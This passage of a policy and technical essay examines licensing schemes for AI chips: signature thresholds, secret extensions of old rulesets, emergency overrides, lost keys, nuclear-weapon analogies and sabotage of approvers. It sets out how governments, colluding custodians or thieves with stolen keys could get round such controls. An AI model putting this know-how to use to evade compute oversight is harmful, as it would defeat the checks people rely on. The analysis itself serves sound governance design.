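A baseline ruleset is attractive because no approver can take it away, but its main defect is that keeping this guarantee makes any fault in it permanent. An approver who could replace a faulty baseline could also replace it with one that permitted nothing, so to keep that guarantee the chip has to refuse all replacements.

Several kinds of fault are likely. The second processor might miscount the chips in a cluster under unusual conditions. Researchers might discover that users can bypass an approved model's safeguards with certain prompts. Or the rule might work as designed but become outdated. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then in five years a cluster of 16 chips could do what takes 512 today.

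Approvers could offer a corrected baseline and make accepting it a condition of the next ordinary license. Most owners would accept it to keep their research chips working. The old fault would then remain only on chips whose owners had stopped asking for licenses, which might include smuggled and stolen chips. However, approvers could use the same condition to make owners accept a much harsher baseline, and the promise would then protect only owners who could do without licenses.

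One compromise is to have two layers. A very small allowance, perhaps a few chips working alone, would be permanently fixed in the hardware. A more generous list of approved models would be stored in firmware and last for a fixed term, such as two years. Approvers could correct the list when they renewed it, but they couldn't shorten its term. A newly discovered fault would last at most one term, and an owner would always know how much longer the list would keep its services running. The hospital would be safe through any absence that ended before the list expired.

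Designers could also write the tightening into the permanent rule at the start. A limit of 16 chips might fall to eight after a year and keep halving every year, which would offset the assumed improvement in algorithms without giving anyone the power to revoke the allowance. The limit would reach a single chip after four years, so older machines could do little once their licenses expired. The schedule would also need a clock that the owner couldn't slow. Nobody could speed up the schedule if algorithms improved faster than the designers expected.

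## When approvers disagree: extensions, vetoes and secret renewals

Longer licenses and reduced operation give absent approvers time to return, but the extra time may not help when approvers disagree. If several governments share control of a renewal and disagree about it, the number of signatures required determines whether the chips keep running under the old rules or stop.

### How many approvers can be missing

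Suppose five approvers sign renewals and each is reachable 95% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, the chance that all five are reachable at a given moment is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4%. The chance that exactly four are reachable is 5 × 0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.05, or 20.4%. A rule that needs only four signatures therefore allows renewal 97.7% of the time, and one that needs only three allows it 99.9% of the time. Over a year, renewal would be impossible for about 83 days if all five must sign, eight days if four must, and ten hours if three must.

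These figures overstate the risk from short faults, because the approvers don't have to sign at the same moment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the chip's check as a short program that ignores signatures from outside the chip's list of approvers, counts each approver once, and accepts the message when it reaches k valid signatures. An operator can therefore collect signatures over several days. If every outage lasted one day and the operator had four days, the chance of missing at least one of the five signatures would be about one in 32,000.

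### Approvers who fail together

The same figures understate the political risk. A war, a round of sanctions or a treaty dispute can make several approvers unavailable at once for months. Suppose three of the five belong to one alliance and two to another, and the members of each alliance are all absent together 5% of the time. Each approver is still reachable 95% of the time, but the results change because absences within an alliance coincide.

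| Signatures needed | Unrelated absences | Two alliances | All five absent together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

With two alliances, the three-of-five rule fails whenever the larger one is absent, which is 18 days a year instead of the ten hours expected if approvers were absent independently. Needing four signatures is no better than needing five, because the loss of either alliance leaves at most three approvers. Shared absences leave all five approvers available on more days, which makes unanimity easier, but they remove most of the benefit of a lower threshold.

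A good record of availability doesn't rule out a failure that affects many approvers at once. Davies, who oversees ICANN's signing ceremonies for the internet's naming system, writes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that for ten years his team kept a spare day after each ceremony and never used it. Then, in February 2020, a safe wouldn't open, and drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. Two months later, the pandemic kept representatives in several countries at home. The 95% calculation allows for a broken lock, which affects one site, but not for a pandemic.

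ICANN recovered because four representatives passed their credentials to its staff, but governments in a dispute would be very unlikely to give one another their signing keys.

### Unanimous rules and easier extensions

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring more signatures to change the rules than to extend them. The approvers negotiate each new ruleset while a clock in every flexHEG measures the time left on the current one, perhaps three months at the start. If they all sign the new ruleset, owners install it before the old one expires. If they can't agree, a smaller number, such as a majority, can sign a lifetime extension for the current ruleset. If too few sign the extension, the chips stop or fall back to a baseline ruleset.

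Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others. Without it, a majority could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in one country. But it also lets any approver who is comfortable with a risk block a rule against it, and a larger group is more likely to include such an approver.

Unanimity also protects the list of approvers. *Technical Options* notes that an update could change who signs future updates and how many signatures are required. If three of five approvers could sign any update, those three could remove the other two. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but it also prevents four approvers from replacing a fifth who has disappeared for good. The four could keep extending the old rules indefinitely but could not change them.

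The number of signatures needed to extend a ruleset affects negotiations long before the ruleset expires. If one signature is enough, an approver who likes the current rules can refuse every proposed change and keep extending them. If every approver must sign, the chips stop if the approvers can't agree, and all of them negotiate under that threat.

### Refusing to sign as a threat

Suppose the current ruleset expires on June 30 and the scheme has no extensions. In early June, one government announces that it will sign the next ruleset only if the others share their best AI models. Its refusal would stop chips everywhere, including its own, so the threat is most believable from a government with few chips to lose. A country with 2% of the world's AI chips would stop 49 chips elsewhere for each one it stopped at home.

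A government that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules would lose none of them if the ruleset expired. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous because expiry would shut down its rivals' chips altogether instead of just keeping them under the old rules. The government could also hide its motive by claiming to object to a clause in the new rules.

Extensions would let the other four governments keep their chips running without the fifth, but those governments would still be at a disadvantage. They would need all five signatures to loosen the rules and catch up, or to issue a firmware repair for the flaw that the fifth government had used.

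### Choosing the extension threshold

Suppose an extension needs signatures from e of the n approvers. Any e approvers can then sign one, even without telling the rest, and any n − e + 1 can block one, as with licenses. Raising e by one means that a secret extension takes one more approver, but also that blocking an open extension takes one fewer.

| Approvers (n) | Needed to extend, openly or secretly (e) | Needed to block (n − e + 1) |
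|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Blocking a new rule that needs k of n votes to pass takes n − k + 1 opponents, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. If three of five votes can pass a rule, two opponents can't stop it, because the other three can still pass it.

Three approvers are uncomfortably few at any threshold. If an extension needs a majority, any two of the three can block it until the third meets their demands. The same two could also extend old rules without the third's knowledge. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, either abuse would require five approvers to collude.

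Adding approvers helps only if they act separately. If the five approvers again split into alliances of three and two, a threshold of three lets the larger alliance extend the rules in secret or block an extension, while the smaller can do neither. With a threshold of four, either alliance can block an extension. With a threshold of two, either can extend the rules in secret. In a serious dispute, the five approvers would act as two blocs, and no threshold would prevent both kinds of abuse.

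### Renewing the old rules in secret

Suppose the ruleset that expires on June 30 is version 7. On June 10, all five governments respond to new evidence of danger by signing version 8, which halves the size of the largest permitted training run. If one signature is enough for an extension, one of the five could also secretly sign an extension of version 7 until September 30 and install it in a few of its data centers. The chips there would accept the signature and could not detect that version 8 existed.

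The government could repeat this every quarter. It would gain more than by openly refusing to sign version 8, because its rivals would have accepted the lower limit believing the government had too.

A thief with a stolen key could do the same without the approver knowing. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a similar attack on public logs of web certificates, in which an attacker with the right stolen signing keys shows chosen victims false records while everyone else sees the real ones.

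Even an honest extension can delay stricter rules. Suppose a majority extends version 7 by three months during a deadlock, and all five governments agree on version 8 a week later. Owners could keep following the old rules until the extension ran out, nearly three months after the agreement. Two-week extensions would limit the delay to two weeks, but a three-month deadlock would then require about seven of them, and each would give the opponents another chance to refuse.

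### Higher thresholds and version checks

Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies for secret extensions, and approvers could combine them. The simplest is to require more signatures. If an extension needs three of five signatures instead of one, a cheating government must recruit two others, either of which might expose it. However, three governments could then block an extension, which previously would have taken all five. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because a group could threaten to block extensions to insist on greater safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

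Another remedy is for chips to attest to their firmware version. If a chip reported version 7 in July, when no public extension existed, the report would expose the secret extension. To keep the owner from switching back to version 7 after reporting version 8, the chip would store in secure memory the lowest version it will accept, and installing version 8 would raise that minimum to 8.

Neither measure affects a chip that never installs version 8 and never reports. The cheating government could claim it had lost those chips, which is the missing chips problem again.

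Operating licenses could help here, because once version 8 was in force, approvers would issue only licenses that required it, and a hidden chip running version 7 would soon stop. But this depends on who signs the licenses. To keep any one state from disabling its rivals' chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. The cheating government could then license its own hidden chips to run version 7. Requiring a rival's signature as well would prevent this, but the rival could then stop those chips by refusing to sign.

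### Signing devices that keep a record

The third remedy restricts the approvers instead of the chips. Each approver would store its private key inside a flexHEG processor, which would put a serial number or date on everything it signed and keep a record. The device would not sign two approvals with conflicting lifetimes. For example, once it had signed version 8 for July to September, it would not extend version 7 over the same months. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

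Computer scientists use the term "equivocation" for making conflicting statements to different parties. It matters in networks where many computers must agree even though some may be cheating. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) distinguishes detecting equivocation from preventing it. Honest computers can detect it by obtaining both statements, though a cheating computer may hide one. A trusted component can prevent it by attaching each identification number to at most one statement.

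Some of the hardware already exists. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) describes TrInc, a small trusted counter that never gives two messages the same number. According to *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019), counters that only go up are available in commercial security hardware, including the trusted platform modules in many ordinary computers.

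But a counter alone would not stop a secret extension. The device could sign version 8 as number 41 and the extension of version 7 as number 42, without repeating a number. The counter would still help the other governments detect the extension, because when they received number 43, they would see that 42 was missing and could demand to know what it was.

To prevent the extension, the device would have to number periods of time instead of messages and sign only one approval for each period. This could hinder honest approvers. A device that had extended version 7 for July to September would not sign version 8 for those months, even if all five governments urgently wanted it. It would also not sign a corrected version 8 if someone found a bug in the first one. Shorter periods would reduce both problems but require more frequent signing.

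Power failures are also a risk, because a device that loses its latest count in a sudden restart might use the same number twice. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) describes a safeguard in which the device saves its count before a planned shutdown, along with the value of a permanent hardware counter. After an unplanned restart, the saved value doesn't match the hardware counter, and the device refuses all further requests. An attacker who cuts the power can therefore stop the device from responding but can't make it reuse a number.

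If a signing device for AI chips had this safeguard, a brief power cut would leave its approver unable to sign. A government that wanted to block an extension could unplug its own device and claim it was an accident.

Backup keys would also weaken the protection. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies, but a second device with a copy would have its own record and could sign what the first had refused. To prevent this, the devices would have to share one record, which would be hard to keep up to date if an attack had cut them off from each other.

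Approvers could also let a majority extend the rules, but try to prevent it from doing so in secret. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* proposes that many independent witnesses check and sign each new entry in a public log. With more than 3,000 witnesses, a conspiracy of up to 1,000 could not show different people different versions of the log. AI chips could reject any extension without enough witness signatures. The witnesses would only confirm that they had seen the extension in the log, not judge whether it was wise.

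Three of five governments could still keep the old rules in force during a deadlock, but the other two would know. However, enough witnesses would have to be reachable for each extension. If a large network failure cut them off, the rulesets might expire even though the governments had signed an extension.

### When the parties want a veto

Extensions make sense if a halt would be a failure, but some proposals are meant to let approvers cause one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that approvers could accept that any one of them can stop the industry. AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major party, which might be a fair requirement for a technology that could endanger everyone. They think this would be most practical if a lapse stopped research but let deployed models keep running.

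*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on work toward superintelligence. If a dispute among the parties also stopped the research that the agreement still allowed, they might accept that loss to make sure nobody broke the ban.

Some vetoes are narrower and apply only to large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes digital "votes" and "vetoes" over these runs, using chips that start a job only after all parties have signed it. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists such multiparty control among the features states could require in advanced chips.

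Vetoing one training run doesn't affect a data center's other work, such as the hospital's software in the Friday example. But the approvers need information about the run to judge it, and the developer may want to keep that information secret. Approvers don't need it to refuse to renew a ruleset, but refusing affects every job the ruleset covers.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes a veto over computing that has already started. Regulators would license computing in small amounts, so they could turn off a running model by withholding the next license. A footnote suggests requiring signatures from N of M regulators. One regulator could then halt a model alone only if all M signatures were required.

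The most explicit case for a halting veto is Plan A, a 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under the plan, either country could eventually halt data center chips at any time. The technology may not be ready soon enough, so the plan allows cruder kill switches at first. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that if the deal broke down, each country could use such switches to destroy the computing capacity its rival had built since the deal began.

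The aim is to ensure that neither country gains by leaving the agreement. If one of two signatures were enough to extend a license, either country could leave and keep renewing its own chips. Both would therefore have to sign every extension, so either could halt the chips by refusing to sign.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also calls it "more favorable" if signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them, but he plans for a treaty without this. His treaty would last five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The limits on AI would therefore end if the parties couldn't agree on an extension, whereas the chips would stop if the parties failed to renew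 a chip ruleset that needed every signature.

Finke recounts the history of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The two countries extended it once, by five years. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, and the treaty has since expired. If AI chips had needed both countries' signatures to keep running, a similar quarrel could have stopped them within months.

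Whether a veto makes AI development more cautious depends on which government can best endure a halt. Suppose four governments are content with the current limit on training and a fifth thinks it dangerously high. If one signature can extend the rules, the four can ignore the fifth. If extensions need all five signatures, the fifth can insist on a lower limit and let the chips stop if the others refuse, which is how supporters of a veto want it to work. But a government could also refuse to sign in order to demand a higher limit or a trade concession. The government that would suffer least from a halt has the strongest bargaining position, and that might be the one most worried about AI, one with few chips, or one whose chips no longer obey the rules.

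Requiring every approver's signature for renewal would give each one a veto, but it would also mean that any long outage halted the chips. To avoid this, each approver could leave signed extensions with a custodian, who would release them on schedule unless the approver objected. The chips would then keep running if a cable broke, and an approver could still stop them by objecting. However, an attacker could keep them running by cutting off an approver before its objection reached the custodian. The custodian would therefore have to check regularly that each approver could still get through, and the approvers would have to agree in advance on how many days of silence should stop the releases.

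## Emergency overrides and recovery from lost keys

A custodian with a stock of signed extensions can cover an absence the approvers planned for. An emergency override is a separate way to restart chips, or keep them running, when normal approval has failed and the ordinary plan will not restore it in time. What the override must do depends on the emergency.

The approvers may be willing to sign but unreachable, perhaps because a war has scattered them. In that case, the override has to let the chips run for a limited time and end once the approvers return. Deputies named in advance could trigger the override.

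If a fire or an attack destroys the signing keys, the approvers may all be available and agree, yet still be unable to sign anything the chips will accept. Temporary permission only postpones this problem, because the chips still need a working signing authority. Only someone with a surviving copy of a key, or with another key the chips already trust, can provide one.

A crisis may also require chips immediately, even when the approvers and their keys are safe. A hospital might need its licensed machines during an epidemic, or a grid operator might need a model to help restart power stations after a blackout. The override has to work within minutes on particular machines. Someone close to the crisis, such as the hospital's duty manager, would have to trigger it, and someone else should confirm that the crisis is real.

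Disagreement among approvers is a matter for extension votes. If an override also worked during a deadlock, whoever controlled it would settle the dispute.

Nobody has built an override for licensed AI chips, and Ansari calls enforcement embedded in hardware "largely theoretical".

### Getting a license to an isolated data center

When only the connection has failed, the approvers can still sign a license and send it by another route. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The route doesn't have to be secure, because altering the license would only make it useless.

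The 2024 firmware design needs only one delivery. The main 2025 design needs a courier to make a round trip, because the chips must first send out their random numbers. A power cut during the trip would probably make it useless, since the blocks would generate new numbers when they restarted.

A satellite link would be quicker. Suppose the data center has 10,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each. The blocks would send out 100 million numbers of 16 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes. The returning licenses would add 6.4 gigabytes if each signature took 64 bytes, a common size. A link carrying ten megabits a second could move all of this in under two hours.

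Signing the approvals could take longer than sending them. A device that made 10,000 signatures a second would need nearly three hours to sign for this data center and about 12 days for a hundred like it. After a long outage, all the data centers would need approvals at once, so the approvers would need spare signing capacity and a list of which data centers to approve first.

### Keeping a copy of the keys

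Petrie proposes protecting keys from destruction with encrypted backups in several places, strict control over who can enter those places, and hardware security modules. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it to sign messages on request, so the key never enters an ordinary computer. It protects against theft better than against loss, because a fire would destroy the key along with the module.

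An encrypted backup is useful only while someone can decrypt it. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's experts on keys, had to cancel an online election because it couldn't decrypt the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that three trustees each held part of the key, the system needed all three parts, and one trustee had permanently lost his. The association decided to require only two of the three parts when it repeated the vote.

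If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their part of the key in a given year, and the losses are unrelated, that change lowers the chance of failure from about 3%, when all three trustees are needed, to about 0.03%, when any two are enough. However, two trustees could then collude. The cryptographers could vote again after losing their key, but approvers whose chips accept only the lost key could not try again.

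Petrie also suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips, mainly to limit what a thief could do with one stolen key. Separate keys would also limit the damage from losing one. If a million chips were divided into 20 batches, destroying one key would disable 50,000 of them. A hospital that bought its chips from two batches would keep some of them running. The benefit disappears if the approvers store all 20 keys in the same building.

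Some of Petrie's defenses against attackers make accidental loss of secrets more dangerous. If a chip mixes several kinds of security block, losing the signing secrets for any one kind would disable it. The blocks that use no cryptography need the most storage, at 10,000 secret bits each. With 1,000 of them on each of a million chips, the approver would have to preserve 1.25 terabytes of secrets, which is much harder to copy into a vault than a single short key.

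### What the chip must accept before it is sold

Petrie hardwired the public key in his 2025 design so that nobody could set the wrong one after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. The chip can therefore never accept a new authority. If every copy of the matching private key is lost, the chip will use up its remaining allowance and stop permanently.

A manufacturer could wire a second public key into its chips for recovery and keep the matching private key unused in a vault. It would have to decide this before making the chips, and the vault would give thieves another target.

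The 2024 firmware design is easier to repair because Petrie puts the regulator's public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer can replace it by signing an update. The chip checks its firmware before it looks for a license, so even a chip without a license could load the new version. However, this also lets anyone who holds the manufacturer's signing key, including a thief, choose which regulator's licenses the chips accept.

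A flexHEG update can change the list of approvers, so it can also replace lost keys if enough approvers can still sign. If updates need three of five signatures, the approvers can lose two keys and use the other three to install replacements, but if they lose three keys, they can't recover.

If every approver must sign, one lost key is enough to block an update. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Part II* of the flexHEG reports, *Technical Options*, that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. Four of five approvers could then replace a lost key, while changes to the rules would still need all five. But four approvers could expel the fifth by falsely claiming that its key was lost. Designers would also have to make sure that a chip can install updates after it has locked down, or a key replacement signed one day late would be useless.

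The internet's naming system recently replaced the master key that millions of machines trust, a change that took more than two years even though the old key still worked. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) announced the new key in July 2024. IANA planned to publish it in the system from January 2025, nearly two years before the switch. Publishing it early also made it possible to switch sooner in an emergency.

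Computers that check the system's signatures had to see the new key for 30 days before trusting it automatically. They accept the new key because the old one has signed it, so the keyholders have to introduce it before they lose the old key. The wait gives them time to react if someone who has stolen the old key tries to introduce a false one. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the computers supplying data had adopted the new key, and warned that any signature-checking computer without it on October 11 would stop finding internet addresses.

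ICANN switched to the new key on schedule but had received reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's cancellation for January 2027.

An administrator whose computer missed the change can enter the new key by hand. A licensed chip can't allow this, because its owner could enter a key of their own. If 5% of a million chips missed a similar change, 50,000 would stop. Many of them might have been in storage during the change, including spares that a hospital had bought for emergencies.

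### One override, worked through

The following design is an illustration that nobody has built or tested. It uses chips with Petrie's 2024 firmware because they can accept licenses signed in advance. Its five approvers want hospitals and grid operators to be able to keep working for up to 12 days when the approvers are unavailable.

1. At an ordinary meeting, the approvers sign four emergency licenses for each of 2,000 named chips. Each license works once, on one chip, for three days at full speed.
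2. They seal the licenses by encrypting them, with a different key for each site and each three-day round, and leave the sealed files at the sites.
3. They divide each unsealing key among three custodians, such as a health ministry, a grid regulator and a court, so that any two can reconstruct it.
4. In an emergency, the site's operator contacts the custodians. If two of them agree that the emergency is real, they release their parts of the key. They could read these out over a telephone or radio if the internet is down.
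5. The operator unseals the licenses. Each chip checks the signature, blows one of four fuses reserved for emergency licenses, and runs for three days.
6. The custodians' devices number and record every release, and send the record to all five approvers as soon as they can reach them. Before issuing more ordinary licenses, the approvers require attestation of how many emergency fuses each chip has blown.

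The separate fuses keep emergency licenses out of the ordinary numbering, where each renewal makes lower-numbered licenses unusable. The numbered record is based on an idea that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes for the approvers' own signing devices.

Medicine has a similar arrangement, called "break the glass", for opening a patient's records when the patient can't consent. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a version that requires verified evidence of an emergency, discloses no more than necessary and holds the people involved accountable. For chips, an equivalent of limited disclosure would be a license that lets them run only the hospital's approved programs. Petrie mentions licenses for specific models as future work.

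Checking the evidence takes time that a hospital may not have. Designers could let the duty manager issue a two-hour license without anyone else's approval while the custodians investigate. An owner who abused this power would gain only two hours of computing.

ICANN's plan for its 2020 signing ceremony offers a model for deciding who may trigger an override. The head of the affiliate that runs the naming system could abandon the normal ceremony, and ICANN's president could order one with only local staff. Only the board could suspend signing altogether. Outsiders could watch the staff-only ceremony live and raise objections. Kühne reports on the website RIPE Labs that the staff postponed less urgent tasks, including replacing trusted representatives. An override for chips should likewise not allow changes to the list of approvers, because a temporary group could use them to make itself permanent.

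### False emergencies and stolen seals

If two custodians collude, they can declare a false emergency, which the chips can't distinguish from a real one. With the help of the chips' owners, they could use all 8,000 licenses, but they couldn't create any more because they have no signing key.

That limits the damage. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, 2,000 chips running for 12 days would perform about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a twelfth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The custodians could do more harm by running a dangerous model that someone had already trained. If each copy needed 16 chips, they could run 125 copies at once.

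The custodians would be much more dangerous if they held an emergency signing key, because they could license any chip for as long as they liked. Petrie's main 2025 design would need such a key, since approvers can't sign its licenses in advance. His variant with a counter could use sealed licenses instead.

A thief who copies the sealed files gains nothing without the key parts from two custodians. Stealing those too has the same result as collusion, except that the custodians' devices record no release and the approvers receive no notice. A copied file also shows no sign of the theft. By contrast, when ICANN's representatives mailed in their credentials in 2020, they used opaque wrapping and tamper-evident bags so that the staff could see whether anyone had opened them, Domain Incite reported.

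The approvers couldn't recall the stolen licenses. In the next ordinary license, they could include an instruction to blow the remaining emergency fuses, but an owner working with the thief wouldn't install that license. That owner's chips would run for up to 12 days after their ordinary licenses ran out.

An override thus makes a licensing system about as secure as its easiest route to approval. If ordinary licenses need four of five approvers and emergency licenses need two of three custodians, a forger will target the custodians. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful forgery is 1% through the approvers and 5% through the custodians. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Making the approvers' keys perfectly secure would lower that chance only to 5%.

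Key backups, recovery keys and the manufacturer's firmware key can also be used to get chips approved. Limiting how long an emergency license lasts and how many chips it covers reduces what a thief can do with it, but doesn't make it harder to steal. A backup of the main signing key has no such limits, so it needs much stronger protection than the sealed emergency licenses.

### Locks and letters for nuclear weapons

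Nuclear weapons must meet a similar pair of demands. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise, which insiders call the "always/never rule". One safety standard allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance, over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, that it will detonate before receiving the signals that enable and arm it.

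The United States relies heavily on codes to prevent unauthorized use. Devices called permissive action links block the arming or launch of a weapon until someone enters the right code. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers also need an authorization code from outside. If no code arrives, the crew can't use the weapon, so the "always" half of the rule depends on someone with authority surviving and getting a message through.

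The Air Force once called a related practice "Fail Safe". European Leadership Network (2025) quotes a memorandum in which bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order. In chip terms, this is fail-closed, because the bombers don't attack if no order arrives.

Britain made a different choice for its submarines. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once the defense ministry's senior policy officer for the system, reports that they have no permissive action links and infers that each one sails with everything it needs to launch. The reason is a policy of "last resort". Britain is small enough that one devastating attack might destroy both its government and its means of sending orders, and it wants an enemy to know that its submarines could still respond.

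In a crisis, Britain's prime minister can name deputies to decide on a nuclear launch if the prime minister dies. Each new prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine commander with instructions in case the government is destroyed. A commander may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that an attack has done this. The letter, whose contents only the prime minister knows, can order retaliation or forbid it.

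The submarine has no coded lock, but legal authority to use British nuclear weapons rests solely with the prime minister. UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* reports that the government told Parliament that closer cooperation with France, announced in July 2025, did not change this.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares control of AI chips by several parties to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The comparison is weakest when approvers don't respond. A missing code normally changes nothing for a nuclear weapon, which is meant to sit unused, but a missing license stops a chip that runs all day. A nuclear state hopes never to test the "always" half of the rule, which requires that authorized use always work, but chip approvers would have to satisfy it at every renewal.

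The British arrangement also depends on trusting the crew. The navy selects and trains its commanders, and they follow the letter because they accept the prime minister's authority. A chip's owner, however, may be the person the license is meant to restrain. Giving that owner a working chip and a sealed letter of instructions would be equivalent to failing open.

Nuclear states also guard far fewer objects. Britain set a limit of 40 warheads per submarine in 2010, whereas millions of AI chips sit in commercial buildings. A president or prime minister can also decide alone, while many chip proposals divide authority among governments. Gower gives a closer precedent, the American Thor missiles that Britain's air force operated from 1958 to 1963 under "dual-key" control, which required both countries to consent to a launch. If one government refused or couldn't be reached, the missiles couldn't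 be launched, and AI chips under the same rule would stop.

Emergency permission for chips, unlike permission for a launch, can be limited to a few machines for a few days. If someone mistakenly granted a three-day license for a hospital's 50 chips, it would expire before the chips could do much computing.

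## Sabotage, outages and the cost of each default

The emergency licenses in the last example would keep 2,000 chips running, but an attack on the approvers could stop every chip that depends on their renewals. A saboteur can stop fail-closed chips without entering a data center, by preventing the renewals. A single attack, software fault or political decision could block renewals for many data centers at once.

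Some governments might want to sabotage AI data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival were about to use it to dominate the world, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Its argument is based on states' incentives, not on a record of attacks. Today a saboteur would have to attack each data center separately, but licensing would give them all a shared weak point.

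A saboteur might also prefer to target the approvers because stopping renewals destroys no buildings, and the chips can restart once renewals resume. But the lapse would stop a hospital's software as well as the rival's training run. It would also stop the saboteur's own chips if they used the same approvers, so the approvers of a worldwide scheme would be a less tempting target than a single country's regulator.

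### Attacks on the approvers

An attacker who can only block renewals must keep blocking them until the chips' current licenses expire. If chips hold seven-day licenses and renew them daily, that takes at least six days. Where any three of five approvers can sign, the attacker must stop three of them from issuing licenses for that whole period, even if they move to other servers or send licenses by courier. The attack is much easier if the operator renews at the last moment. If a data center waits until Friday to renew licenses that are about to expire, an attacker who knows its schedule can wait until Friday afternoon to start blocking renewals.

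One successful strike would be enough to destroy the keys and disable the chips for good. An attacker who had the only surviving copy could demand a ransom instead. If a million chips had cost $30,000 each, the attacker would control $30 billion of hardware.

An attacker could also trick the approvers into signing something harmful. Suppose the same engineers write a new ruleset for five governments to review and sign, and an intruder hides a fault in it that will halt the chips a week later. All five governments might sign without noticing the fault. Requiring more signatures wouldn't help unless each government tested the ruleset on its own chips before signing. The test would also have to run past the date when the fault takes effect, for instance by setting the test chips' clocks forward.

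One of Petrie's design goals is to keep anyone from using the security blocks to stop legitimate work. His countermeasures deal with thieves, intruders and broken connections. He leaves open who the approvers should be and how they should decide, so the design offers no protection against an approver that refuses to sign.

### Pressure from a supplier state

A government that controls the licenses can stop another country's chips without attacking them. Approvers who share control can threaten one another, but a country that buys licensed chips and holds no key can't threaten in return.

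Something similar has happened with ordinary software. In July 2025 Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost access to its Microsoft email and messaging accounts soon after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut it off. Microsoft restored the accounts within days. A refinery can switch to another email provider fairly quickly, but a country whose AI chips had all stopped would have to buy new ones.

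Buyers can also react to tracking or shutdown features that nobody has shown to exist. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The United States blocked the chip's sale in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On July 31, before sales had properly restarted, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The agency pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It presented no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down this way.

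Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered on August 5 in a company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, and he opposed proposals to require them. He argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, and that hackers and hostile governments would look for it. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to listen in. Researchers found weaknesses in it. Reber also rejected a comparison with tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are software features that the owner chooses to use.

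Despite the denial, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, Bloomberg reported later that August. China had other reasons to discourage purchases, including its wish to build up its own chipmakers, so the security complaint may not have been decisive. But if a suspicion could contribute to lost sales, a license requirement in American law would contribute more, because it would confirm that another government could stop the chips.

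Publishing the rules, as Dalrymple proposes for flexHEGs, would reassure a buyer that the chips have no hidden off switch, but a foreign government would still control the known one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. That would do more to reassure China if China were one of those states, but it would also let China license chips that the others wanted to stop.

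### What the Chip Security Act would require

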